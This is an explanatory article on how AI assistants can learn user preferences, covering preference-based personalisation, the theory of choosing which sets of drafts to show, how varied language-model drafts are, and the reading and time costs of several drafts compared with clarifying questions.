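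Later work casts doubt on how well PReF handles new users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) retested it on simulated users with very diverse tastes. For users in its training data, PReF predicted the preferred response 94.4 per cent of the time, compared with 90.3 per cent for a model that treats everyone alike. For new users, PReF's accuracy was only 81.1 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other model.

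VRF represents each user as a range of possible tastes instead of a single estimate. In simulations, it reached 95.1 per cent accuracy for new users. On PRISM, a collection of choices by real people, it scored 61.6 per cent for new users, compared with 60.2 for the impersonal model and 50 for guessing. The large gains in simulations seem to shrink to very little with real people, perhaps because simulated users follow their assigned tastes far more faithfully.

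Other methods reportedly need fewer choices. The accuracy of *P-GenRM* (2026), another model of individual users' preferences, rose from 59.8 per cent with one example pair to 72.7 with three, but did not improve with a fourth. Shen and colleagues found improvements from 10 comparisons in summaries, image captions and stories. They blend up to 29 specialised versions of a model using weights inferred for each user, and simulated users preferred the result to an equal blend.

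Yet after 10 or even 25 comparisons, their system's estimate of the weights was barely more certain than at the start. Evidently, even a rough estimate of the user's taste can improve the output. Real users might also need more comparisons than the simulated users did, because the simulated users judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers kept only the choices that agreed.

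### Questions for a new user

A system can also use other people's preferences to decide what to ask. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the "cold start", when a system has no history for a user. Its method, CAPE, learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together. It then asks a new user to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they want a certain quality, such as humour. It updates its estimates by Bayes' rule and chooses the next question by how much information the answer should give. If someone strongly rejects a conversational tone, CAPE may ask next about formal definitions. It also predicts preferences it never asks about.

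Each task had 15 possible qualities, and a user typically cared about two to four of them. After five questions, CAPE's responses scored an average of 80.8 per cent on a scale where 0 is a response written with no knowledge of the user's preferences and 100 is one written with full knowledge.

Much of that score came from other people's preferences. Assuming the average profile without asking anything scored between 72 and 82 per cent, depending on the subject. Asking five questions added four to six points. Choosing the questions adaptively instead of at random saved about one question.

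The results from CAPE's five questions and PReF's 15 comparisons measure different things. CAPE's score comes from a language model judging how well a response fits a simulated profile, while PReF's 67 per cent comes from people choosing between responses. CAPE's simulated users can always rate a quality or say they have no preference, but a real user who has to see examples first may give a number anyway, and CAPE would then spread the error to related preferences. However, a rating takes only a moment, while a comparison requires reading two whole responses.

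### Does a choice carry over to the next task?

Fifteen comparisons require as many replies from the user as five questions on each of three occasions. If the system can reuse the results, the user makes the comparisons only once and gives fewer replies overall from the fourth occasion on. But the user has to make new comparisons if their taste changes with the task.

Bose and colleagues assume that a person's preferences change from task to task. Someone may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology, so in their view a system can know little about what even a long-time user wants from a new task. Shen and colleagues fit separate weights for summaries, captions and stories. The preferences of PReF's volunteers carried over from one set of prompts to another, but only within a single session and a single kind of activity.

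Peng and colleagues ran a slightly harder test. Twelve new users first described in writing the interfaces they like, then made eight comparisons. The system works much like the wedding calculation, with earlier participants in place of the four types. Each choice gives more weight to the earlier participants who chose the same way. The system then selected designs for 20 new prompts, each for a different type of screen. Its selections won 60 per cent of their comparisons with the alternatives. When a language model selected from the same designs using the written description, its selections won 51 per cent.

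The study with new users can't show that their eight choices were responsible for the system's win on new screens, because it had no version that ignored those choices. Knowledge of what people generally like may explain most of the win. In an earlier test on recorded judgements, the system predicted a new user's preferences with 61.1 per cent accuracy before any choices and 62.1 per cent after eight, so nearly all of its accuracy came from the earlier participants' data.

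Some tastes probably carry over better than others. When Peng and colleagues split the prompts into two halves, participants who stressed readability over polish in one half nearly always did so in the other (a correlation of 0.92). The correlation for light or dark colours was only 0.53, and it rests on about seven people. Both correlations are based on the reasons participants gave, not the screens they chose. None of these studies tested whether choices in one kind of writing, such as wedding messages, predict choices in another, such as letters of complaint.

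Until someone tests this, an assistant should give an old choice less weight when the task changes. Suppose it estimates an even chance that a taste for warmth in the wedding message also applies to the next kind of letter, and that otherwise the old choice is uninformative. The 0.69 probability it learned from one pick then falls to about 0.60, halfway back to 0.5, and the assistant still has good reason to offer a formal draft.

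## Which drafts should the assistant show?

Suppose the assistant can show one more draft and estimates a 60 per cent chance that the user wants warmth again. A second warm letter would probably please the user. If the assistant showed a formal letter instead, the user would probably prefer the warm one, but their choice would show whether they still want warmth. The assistant seems to have to choose between pleasing the user and learning about them.

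Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that when users pick without error and the assistant asks only once, the best set of k items to recommend is also the best set of k items to ask about. Their 2020 paper, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, gives the full theory, including what happens when users make mistakes. Both papers are about recommending products such as laptops and flats, but the argument works for anything that has a utility, including drafts.

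### Two ways to value a set of drafts

Take two equally likely types of user and three possible drafts of a message:

| Draft | Utility if the user wants a formal message | Utility if the user wants a warm message | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Warm | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Middle | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the assistant can send only one draft, it should send the middle one. If it can send two, it should send the formal one and the warm one, which gives every user a 10. Sending the middle and formal drafts instead would still give a 10 to users who want a formal message, but only a 7 to users who want warmth, for an average of 8.5.

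Viappiani and Boutilier call this average the expected utility of selection (EUS). For error-free picks, it is

EUS(S) = sum over types of P(type) × (utility of the best draft in S for that type)

The assistant can also treat the set S purely as a question. After the pick, it updates its beliefs and delivers whatever output now looks best, which may be one it hasn't shown. The average utility of that output is the expected posterior utility (EPU):

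EPU(S) = sum over picks of P(pick) × (expected utility of the best possible output, given that pick)

The value of information is the EPU minus the expected utility of the best output without asking, which here is 7.

| Drafts shown | EUS: the user keeps the pick | EPU: the assistant may write another | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal and warm | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Middle and formal | 8.5 | 10 | 3 |
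| Middle and warm | 8.5 | 10 | 3 |
| Two copies of middle | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The assistant learns as much about what the user wants by showing the middle and formal drafts as by showing the formal and warm ones. A user who picks the middle draft must want warmth, so the assistant can then write the warm message, but the user has to wait for that draft and read it. Formal and warm is the only pair with the top score in both columns.

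An assistant should not simply rank drafts by their average utility and show the top few. In the last row, two middle drafts have the highest averages but make the worst pair. In an example that Viappiani and Boutilier borrow from earlier work, half the customers for a laptop care only about processor speed and the other half only about battery life. Two compromise laptops have the highest expected utility, at 0.55 each, compared with 0.525 for each of the two extreme ones. But as a pair, the compromise laptops have an expected utility of only 0.60, compared with 1 for the extremes.

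### Why the best drafts also make the best question

The proof relies on taking any set of drafts and showing, in place of each one, what the assistant would deliver if the user picked it.

Applying this to the weaker pair, middle and formal, changes one draft. If the user picks the formal draft, the assistant would deliver it as is, so it stays. If the user picks the middle draft, the assistant would deliver a warm one instead, so the warm draft replaces the middle one. The new pair is formal and warm, and the EUS rises from 8.5 to 10.

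This step can never make things worse. Under the old plan, the user picked a draft and received the output that the assistant matched to that pick. Now all those outputs are on the screen, so the user can take the one they would have received, or a different one if they like it better. The new set, which we can call T(S), is therefore worth at least as much to show as the old set was to ask about:

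EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S)

A set of drafts S is also worth at least as much when the assistant uses it as a question as when it offers the drafts to choose from, because the assistant can always deliver the draft the user picks. In symbols, EPU(S) ≥ EUS(S).

Now let S* be the best set of drafts to show, and suppose some other set S of the same size made a better question. Then

EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S) > EPU(S*) ≥ EUS(S*)

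So T(S) would be better to show than S*, which contradicts the assumption that S* was the best. No such S can exist.

This means the user can stop after picking from the best set, because the pick is already the best output the assistant could deliver with what it now knows. It also means the assistant gains nothing by asking about mock drafts that it couldn't deliver.

The assistant can choose which drafts to show without knowing how likely each type of user is. Viappiani and Boutilier prove a parallel result for a system that has only a list of possible user types and is designed to limit the worst loss. In the example, showing the middle and formal drafts can leave a user 3 points short of their ideal draft, while showing the formal and warm drafts leaves nobody short.

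### When users pick the wrong draft

The best set of at most k drafts to show is still the best set of at most k to ask about when the user's mistakes follow the constant noise model. In this model, the user picks each inferior draft with a fixed small probability, however bad it is.

The words "at most" matter because a careless user may do better with fewer drafts. If users pick the wrong draft 10 per cent of the time, showing the formal and warm drafts is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, still well above the 7 for the middle draft alone. If they pick the wrong one more than 37.5 per cent of the time, the assistant should send only the middle draft.

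Under the logit rule, where mistakes become rarer as the gap in utility grows, the equivalence is only approximate. The best set to show can fall short of the best question, but by no more than

s × L((k − 1) / e)

Here s is the noise scale and L is the Lambert W function, which gives the number x for which x·eˣ equals its input. With s = 1, the limit is 0.28 points of utility for two drafts and 0.46 for three. It is this small because the worse a draft is, the less likely the user is to pick it. With two drafts, the expected loss is greatest when they differ by about 1.28 points, and the user then picks the worse one 22 per cent of the time. The formal and warm drafts differ by 8 points, so a user would pick the worse one about once in 3,000 picks.

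When the user's picks are very noisy, the best drafts to show can differ from the best drafts to ask about. This happened in one example with five items, but the best pair for each purpose differed in value by only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Users' mistakes also limit how many drafts are worth showing. Viappiani and Boutilier simulated people choosing among 187 student flats, with logit noise in their choices. The sets built by their main method were most valuable when they contained eight flats. Adding more slightly lowered the value, because each extra flat was another chance to pick badly. The simulation didn't count the effort of reading, so the best number for real users is probably smaller.

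### Finding a good set

Checking every possible set soon becomes too slow. In the simulations, finding the best three flats this way took 98 seconds, while a greedy algorithm took 0.07 seconds. It starts with the best single item, then keeps adding whichever item raises the EUS most.

Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, if the user picks without error, the greedy set of k drafts achieves at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ of the best possible value. This is 75 per cent for two drafts, 70 per cent for three, and never below 63 per cent. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a new draft never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller part of that set.

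With the three drafts above, the greedy algorithm picks the middle draft first and then adds the formal or the warm one. That pair scores 8.5 out of 10, which is lower than the score for the formal and warm drafts together. The replacement step fixes this by swapping out the middle draft, and an assistant can repeat the step until no swap raises the score.

But replacement can get stuck. If the assistant starts with two copies of the middle draft, it learns nothing from the user's pick. The middle draft is still the best output after either pick, so the replacement step returns the same draft. Viappiani and Boutilier avoid this by choosing the starting set with sampled users. They draw a plausible user from the system's current beliefs, add the best item for that user, and repeat this for other sampled users who would prefer an item not yet in the set.

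These shortcuts work well, at least with simulated users whose tastes follow the assumed pattern. When users chose between two flats at a time without error, the greedy method found the best flat after roughly 10 to 15 picks, almost as quickly as exact optimisation. With three flats at a time, showing those with the highest individual scores did poorly in the early rounds. When picks were very noisy and the set of houses was larger, the greedy method sometimes settled on the wrong house.

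### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem compares sets on the assumption that the assistant will deliver a final output right after the user picks a draft. If there will be five rounds, the best first set may be one that makes the next four more useful. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* treats the whole series of questions as a single planning problem. The idea is straightforward, but it is hard to carry out because there are infinitely many possible utilities and questions to plan over.

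It also assumes that users have fixed preferences and that reading drafts takes no time or effort. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that people often construct preferences while deciding, and they describe their approach as a methodological convenience. If Tom's view of warm messages changes as he reads one, the calculation has no fixed utility to use.

The theorem also doesn't compare drafts with other kinds of question, such as "Formal or warm?", because it only shows which choice set is best. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) partly fill this gap in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*. They proved that if an assistant may ask one question with k possible replies, no question is worth more than offering the best set of k outputs, provided the user chooses between them without error. Much like the theorem's proof, theirs replaces each reply with the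 output the assistant would deliver after it, and lets the user choose between those outputs.

So if users choose without error, asking "Formal or warm?" cannot be more useful in a single round than showing the best pair of drafts. But if people answer a question about tone more reliably than they compare two letters, the question may well be more useful.

Cohn and colleagues show that the result also fails when the assistant can ask more than once. In the wedding message example, with its four combinations of tone and reason, suppose that a draft is worth 10 if it matches the user on both and nothing otherwise, and that a user who likes neither draft in a pair picks the first. If the assistant asks about tone and then about the reason, it learns the user's type and delivers a draft worth 10. If it shows two successive pairs of drafts instead, each pick can single out only one type, and the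 final draft is worth 7.5 on average.

Cohn and colleagues found a kind of choice that does work over several rounds. The assistant asks which of k groups of outputs contains the user's favourite, and the best series of these questions is at least as good as any other series of questions with k possible replies each. But choosing between a group of formal messages and a group of warm ones is hardly different from answering "Formal or warm?" So decision theory gives drafts no general advantage over questions about attributes. Which is better depends on the number of rounds, how bad a near miss is, and how accurately people reply.

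### Do language models write different drafts?

Viappiani and Boutilier's system selects from a stock of finished products. A language model has to write its drafts first, and the simplest way to get several is to run the same request several times. This often produces near-copies, in which case the assistant learns nothing from the user's pick and the replacement step makes no progress.

Training is one likely cause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of the problem to "typicality bias", meaning that the people whose ratings help train a model consistently prefer familiar text to novel text. In the example, each rater judges one draft at a time, and the middle draft scores best on average. Training on such ratings would then favour the middle draft, even though several middle drafts make a poor set.

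In April 2025, *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues) tested 20 leading models of the time on requests with many good answers. The models produced much less variety than human writers, and larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. The benchmark groups outputs that are essentially the same and counts the groups, as *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, so ten outputs that express one idea in different words count as one. This measure is closer to what a user needs than a count of different words.

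*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the responses formed just two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. It also found that responses from the same model to the same request usually scored above 0.8 for similarity, on a measure that compares numerical representations of texts and gives identical texts a score of 1.

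*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones instead of two clusters. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of responses, and the weaver in 13.6 per cent. Among responses that offered only one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1 per cent. If each draft has that chance of using the river, a user who receives four independent drafts will get four rivers about half the time.

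Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, though, and the similarity scores exaggerate the problem. Responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the original paper. But in that paper's data, two responses to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, while responses to unrelated requests scored about 0.11. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. There is still some repetition. Pairs of responses in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

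Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody has measured how varied people's answers to these requests are. People might overuse the river as a metaphor for time too, since it is among the oldest. An assistant choosing drafts should not rely on similarity scores, because a formal and a warm refusal of the same invitation could easily score above 0.7, even though the difference in tone is what the user needs to see.

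*PRISM* (October 2026), a training method unrelated to the collection of real people's choices with the same name, starts from the observation that trained models still concentrate on a few familiar kinds of response, so repeated samples are often of the same kinds.

### Asking for several drafts at once

A model that writes each draft separately can't see the others, and a simple remedy is to keep the earlier drafts in its context. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared separate sampling with two alternatives, requesting n responses at once and requesting them one after another with the earlier ones in view. With the same budget, both alternatives produced more variety at similar quality. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues also found that regenerating with earlier answers in view could increase variety. The metaphors about time fit this pattern too,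 since most of the rare comparisons came from responses that listed several.

In verbalized sampling, the prompt asks the model for several responses and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and the system then samples from that list. The idea is that asking for a distribution gets a wider range of jokes from the model, which would give its most typical one if asked for a single joke.

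The probabilities may not contribute much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request to generate all the answers. The figures below give the percentage of possible answers that each covered on a set of simple questions:

| Model | Answers requested | Plain request | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 10 | 48.0 | 44.1 |
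| Llama 8B | 50 | 88.6 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 48.2 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 89.8 | 68.6 |

Part of the gap comes from where the instructions were placed. The original prompt puts them in the system message, where plain instructions also did worse. When both versions were in the user's message, they scored nearly the same with Llama 8B, and verbalized sampling was a few points behind with GPT-4o. Both models are old, and listing simple answers is easier than writing letters. Still, the variety seems to come from the list, and an assistant can ask for a list without the probabilities.

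Asking for originality is less reliable. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, such as asking for an unexpected comparison or telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. The responses became less similar to one another on the researchers' measures. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of the responses they could classify to about 34 per cent. However, the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of responses they couldn't classify roughly doubled. More surprising metaphors also may not bring the user any closer to the one they want.

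### Varying the drafts on purpose

Instead of hoping for differences, an assistant can decide on them before it writes. Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, sort methods by what changes from one draft to the next:

| What changes | Example | Effect on the wedding message |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except chance | Running the same request again | Differences are accidental |
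| Something without meaning | Adding a random string to each request | Differences are still accidental |
| A description of the draft | "Formal, brief" or "warm, chatty" | The assistant knows the intended difference |

They then built two methods that write such descriptions automatically. In Diverse Outline, the model writes a batch of short descriptions together, each with four to six keywords for things like tone, format and perspective. In Keyword, the model first lists the attributes that could vary and several values for each. The program then assembles combinations, each time adding the one that differs on the most attributes from those it already has. In both methods, the model then writes one response for each description.

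Zhang and colleagues tested these descriptions against repeated sampling, verbalized sampling and random strings on five kinds of task, including stories, poems and arguments, with four models. The descriptions produced more varied responses of similar quality. The researchers used a language model to judge how different the responses were, and they didn't measure whether users found one they liked better. But the result is consistent with the example, where running the request twice might produce two middle drafts, worth 7 together, while asking for one formal and one warm draft can deliver the 10.

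A good description is no use if the model ignores it. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a transmission score, the share of the variety in the descriptions that survives in the finished texts:

T = I(Y; Z | X) ÷ H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) measures how varied the descriptions Z are for a request X, and I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the finished text Y reveals about its description, both in bits. Suppose the assistant uses "formal" and "warm" equally often, which is one bit of variety. If a reader can always tell from the text which word the assistant used, T is 1. If the reader is right 89 per cent of the time, T is only about 0.5. If the two texts are indistinguishable, T is 0, and the assistant will draw conclusions about warmth from the user's choice between them, which had nothing to do with warmth.

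*Lost in the Request* (October 2026) used a model to rewrite email requests for testing email agents. When asked for a single rewrite of each request, the model kept using the same stock opening. The paper therefore asked for six versions in one call, assigned each a different framing from a menu, and kept the version whose opening words had appeared least often so far.

*Gacha Decoding* (2026) has the model list options for each design decision in turn, then gives the chosen options to a fresh session that writes the text. It instructs the model to drop any option that conflicts with the request. A message declining a wedding invitation needs the same rule, because a draft that doesn't decline is useless even if it differs from the others.

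Drafts can also be too different from each other, even when no rule about the request would exclude them. A satirical refusal differs from a formal one on most attributes, but hardly anyone would send the satirical one to a colleague. Viappiani and Boutilier criticise recommender systems that define diversity by the attributes of products without considering what users might want. Applied to drafts, their approach would include a draft only if some plausible user would prefer it to every other draft in the set. An assistant can apply this test by first describing a few plausible users, such as a close friend at work and a new employee writing to a manager, and then writing the best message for each.

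Planning how the drafts differ also makes the user's choice easier to interpret. If the assistant writes the formal and warm drafts at the same length and without exclamation marks, it won't mistake Tom's dislike of exclamation marks for a dislike of warmth.

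## How much reading and time do several drafts cost?

Even well-chosen drafts take time to read, and Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem counts that time as zero. A question takes time as well. The user has to read it, think, answer and wait, and then read the output anyway. Let r be the time to read one draft, d the time to decide between several, and q all the time that the question adds:

Time for k drafts = k × r + d

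Time for a question and one draft = q + r

Drafts are quicker when (k − 1) × r + d is less than q.

The reading time is the easiest part to estimate. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, well below the often-quoted 300. At about 240 words a minute, a 200-word draft takes 50 seconds. For the question, assume 25 seconds in total: 5 to read it and 20 to think, type a few words and wait. This figure is a guess, and a lot depends on it. Leaving out the time to decide, the comparison for three drafts looks like this:

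| Output | Reading time for one | Three drafts | One question and one draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line reply (10 words) | 2.5 s | 7.5 s | 27.5 s |
| Short note (50 words) | 12.5 s | 37.5 s | 37.5 s |
| Letter (200 words) | 50 s | 150 s | 75 s |
| Long report (1,000 words) | 250 s | 750 s | 275 s |
| Image (assuming a 3-second look) | 3 s | 9 s | 28 s |

The break-even length is 100 words with two drafts, 50 with three and about 33 with four. The four wedding messages total 81 words, so a user can read them all in about 20 seconds, which is less time than it would take to answer one question. If the user can answer by tapping an option, and the question adds only 8 seconds, the break-even length for three drafts falls to 16 words.

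Reading speed matters less than the length of the drafts. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, according to Brysbaert, so three letters take 120 to 206 seconds. With clarifying questions instead, the same readers need 65 to 94 seconds. People may also read a language model's text slightly more slowly than these speeds suggest. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) used a model trained on eye-tracking data and predicted that language models' rewrites take more time per word to read than the human originals. The rewrites were shorter, though, so their total predicted reading time was slightly lower.

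The table probably overestimates the time users need for long drafts and underestimates the time they need for images. Three versions of one letter repeat much of the same content, so the second and third should take less time to read than the first, and many users will stop reading a draft they dislike after two lines. In a study by Peng and colleagues, participants needed 15 to 24 seconds to judge a pair of app screens, or about 8 to 12 seconds per screen. At 12 seconds per image, three images take 36 seconds, almost the same as the 37 seconds for a question with one image.

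### Do questions make the final draft quicker to read?

The calculation assumes that users read the final draft at the same speed whether or not they have answered a question, but Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that they don't. They asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock, with an assistant whose responses were about 200 words long. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions, each with two options, and the other half got a response straight away.

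Participants who had answered questions reviewed the response for 55 seconds on average, then spent 60 seconds deciding what to change. The others spent 81 seconds on each. These measurements begin when the response arrives, so they leave out the time spent answering. Participants who answered questions saved about 46 seconds after that point, slightly less than the 50 seconds that two questions would take at 25 seconds each. They were also more satisfied.

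Some of the saving was real, because participants who had answered questions got responses that followed their stated preferences, while the assistant chose at random for the other group. But some of it came from checking less. Zheng and colleagues had planted a mistake in two of each person's three responses. In the smart lock task, for example, the user wanted to install the lock themselves and needed it installed within a week. One faulty response let them install it but had it arriving in two weeks. Participants who had answered questions accepted 52 per cent of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39 per cent in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct responses, 76 per cent compared with 61 per cent.

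Participants accepted 60 per cent of responses with a mistake in a part that the questions had covered, compared with 43 per cent of those with a mistake elsewhere. Apparently, when an assistant has just asked about the installation, users assume it will handle the installation correctly. A fair comparison of times would have to count the mistakes that users miss against asking questions, but nobody has quantified this.

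### Picking phrases while writing an email

The best-known experiment on the number of suggestions tested phrases rather than whole drafts. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people write four short emails each, such as birthday wishes to a manager or a request for a reference. Everyone wrote one email with no suggestions, one with a single suggestion at a time, one with three and one with six, in varying order. The suggestions were up to four words long and appeared whenever the writer paused.

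| Suggestions at a time | Mean time per email | Lists from which writers took a phrase | Time to pick a phrase | Accepted phrases they then edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 196 s | | | |
| One | 188 s | 10% | 2.4 s | 26% |
| Three | 209 s | 15% | 4.0 s | 20% |
| Six | 247 s | 19% | 5.5 s | 18% |

More suggestions helped people find usable phrases, and those phrases needed less editing. In the open comments, 22 per cent of participants mentioned inspiration. Buschek and colleagues weigh this gain in ideas against the loss of time, although they measured it by what people accepted and said, not by the quality of the emails. The emails were about 46 words long whichever version people used.

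Six suggestions added 51 seconds to an email that took just over three minutes without any. The differences in time between none, one and three were small enough to be due to chance, so three suggestions may add no time. In lists of six, writers picked the first suggestion 5.8 per cent of the time and the fifth and sixth only 1.6 per cent each. The software listed the most likely suggestions first, so the later ones were probably worse as well as lower down.

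People whose first language wasn't English accepted suggestions more often than native speakers, and extra suggestions raised their acceptance rate more. On average, they were also faster with one suggestion than with none (215 seconds against 234), while native speakers were slightly slower (148 against 140). These time differences could also be due to chance.

The 51 seconds don't apply directly to drafts. Writers accepted about eight phrases per email and ignored most of the lists, so they dealt with dozens of small interruptions in three minutes, whereas a user who gets three drafts makes one decision. But each phrase took only about a second to read, and a draft takes longer. The suggestions came from GPT-2, which is several generations old. Better phrases might save more typing, but six of them would not be much quicker to read.

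### Comparing longer outputs

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a choice between finished outputs. Their 48 participants, who knew some statistics, looked at an AI agent's analyses of questions such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. Reasonable analysts can analyze such questions in different ways and get opposite answers. Each participant saw a single analysis with an extreme result for one question, and three or nine analyses side by side for the other.

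Seeing several analyses took participants about 138 seconds longer. On a nine-point scale, they also rated the task 0.67 points more complex and the presentation 0.41 points more taxing. However, their conclusions moved less towards the extreme results and ended up closer to the middle of the range. Few participants thought of specific alternatives on their own, so part of the extra time went on checking that people skip when they see only one output. This is the opposite of what happened after clarifying questions.

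In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants took only about 26 seconds longer with nine analyses than with three, and the uncertainty is wide enough that the true difference could be zero. The researchers consider three a promising compromise. The small difference depends on their display, a grid with one column per analysis where participants clicked for details. Nine full letters would not fit in such a grid.

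Results from *ABScribe*, an editor that keeps variants of a passage in one place, also suggest that much of the effort of working with several drafts comes from how they are displayed. Reza and colleagues had 12 writers use both *ABScribe* and an editor with a chat assistant. With each editor, the writers had 15 minutes to produce eight versions of each of three passages. Because the number of variants was the same, the lower workload with *ABScribe* came from how it stored and displayed them. One writer said that with the chat assistant, they would have felt pressed to commit early to one sentence.

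Comparing drafts can also seem easy because people don't do it carefully. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found that people who saw many responses from a language model did not report significantly more mental effort than people who saw one. It calls equal effort impossible if someone truly engages with several responses, and suggests that participants may not have engaged enough for a difference to show. In that case, an assistant that treats a careless pick as a considered one will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

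### Can there be too many drafts?

Besides taking longer, having many options might make people choose worse or give up, an effect psychologists call choice overload. The famous example is a tasting stall in a Californian grocery shop, which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper described in *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000). When the stall offered 24 jams, 60 per cent of passing shoppers stopped, but only 3 per cent of those who stopped bought a jar. With six jams, 40 per cent stopped, and 30 per cent of those bought one.

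Later experiments often failed to find the effect. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd pooled 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010) and found that the average effect of a larger choice was close to zero. Results varied widely, with some experiments finding clear overload and others finding that people were better off with more options.

An average effect of zero therefore doesn't rule out overload in a particular case. *Choice Overload* (2015), another meta-analysis, by Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman, identified four conditions that make overload more likely: options that are hard to compare, a difficult task such as choosing under time pressure, uncertainty about one's own preferences, and a goal of choosing rather than just browsing.

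This complicates the case for drafts. Someone like Tom, who forms his preferences while reading, is almost by definition uncertain about them. He needs examples more than someone with settled habits, but he is also more likely to be overwhelmed by a large set of them. Full drafts are also hard to compare because they differ in many small ways at once, and a user with a message to send wants to choose one.

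Offering several drafts avoids choice overload because the sets are small. Most of this research compares about six options with two dozen or more, while an assistant rarely shows more than four texts. Overload is a better argument against Midjourney's grids of 24 pictures, or against design software that produces hundreds of candidates. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025) reports that designers' judgement got worse when they faced a large number of generated designs, and recommends limiting how many a tool shows at once. The paper mentions the old estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but calls for research on the right limit for each task. Seven drafts of a letter would surely be too many to keep in mind.

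### What questions cost

The 25 seconds in the calculation cover only the time the user spends on the question. In a chat, the user is still there when the question arrives, but an agent that works for an hour may ask while its user is in a meeting. It then sits idle until the user returns, and the user also has to recall the task.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent wrongly assumes that all the children live in the state, and the teacher learns about the surcharge for non-residents only at the entrance. One question would have prevented this. But the agent probably made a dozen other assumptions, and confirming them all could have taken the teacher as much effort as looking up the price.

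Some questions also take more work to answer than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) argues against simply counting questions, since a count treats them all alike. It adds one penalty for questions that take a lot of effort to answer and another for those that aren't justified. Tix's participants saw little value in the questions about names, so those would probably count as unjustified. The assistant can save users some typing when it can list likely answers, although a list only helps if it includes the right one.

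In the worst case, the user gives up. The evidence on this comes mostly from surveys and is mixed. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), a chatbot asked survey respondents follow-up questions. Chats in which it asked people to elaborate or stay on topic lasted six minutes on average, compared with three without follow-ups. 88 people dropped out of the group asked to confirm the chatbot's reading of their answers, compared with 43 in the group without follow-ups. But a question-by-question analysis found no increase in dropouts from confirmation requests, and an increase of only 2 to 3 per cent from elaboration requests, at the first question. People who want a letter written have more reason to continue than survey respondents do, but they can also write it themselves.

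### Subtracting the cost from the value

An assistant can weigh these costs against the value of information, the improvement it expects from the user's reply. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a method called REVOIR that does this for questions. At each turn it goes through four steps:

1. A language model lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight.
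2. It proposes several questions, imagines how a user with each intention would answer, and estimates how good its output would be after each answer.
3. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and writing the answer.
4. It asks the best question if the result beats the expected value of acting now. Otherwise it acts.

A message has no length penalty up to a set number of words. The penalty then rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice that number. Answer quality is also scored from 0 to 1, so a long enough question can cancel out the benefit of a perfect answer.

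In one test, the assistant planned meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When the prompt included examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. All the users in these tests were simulated. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

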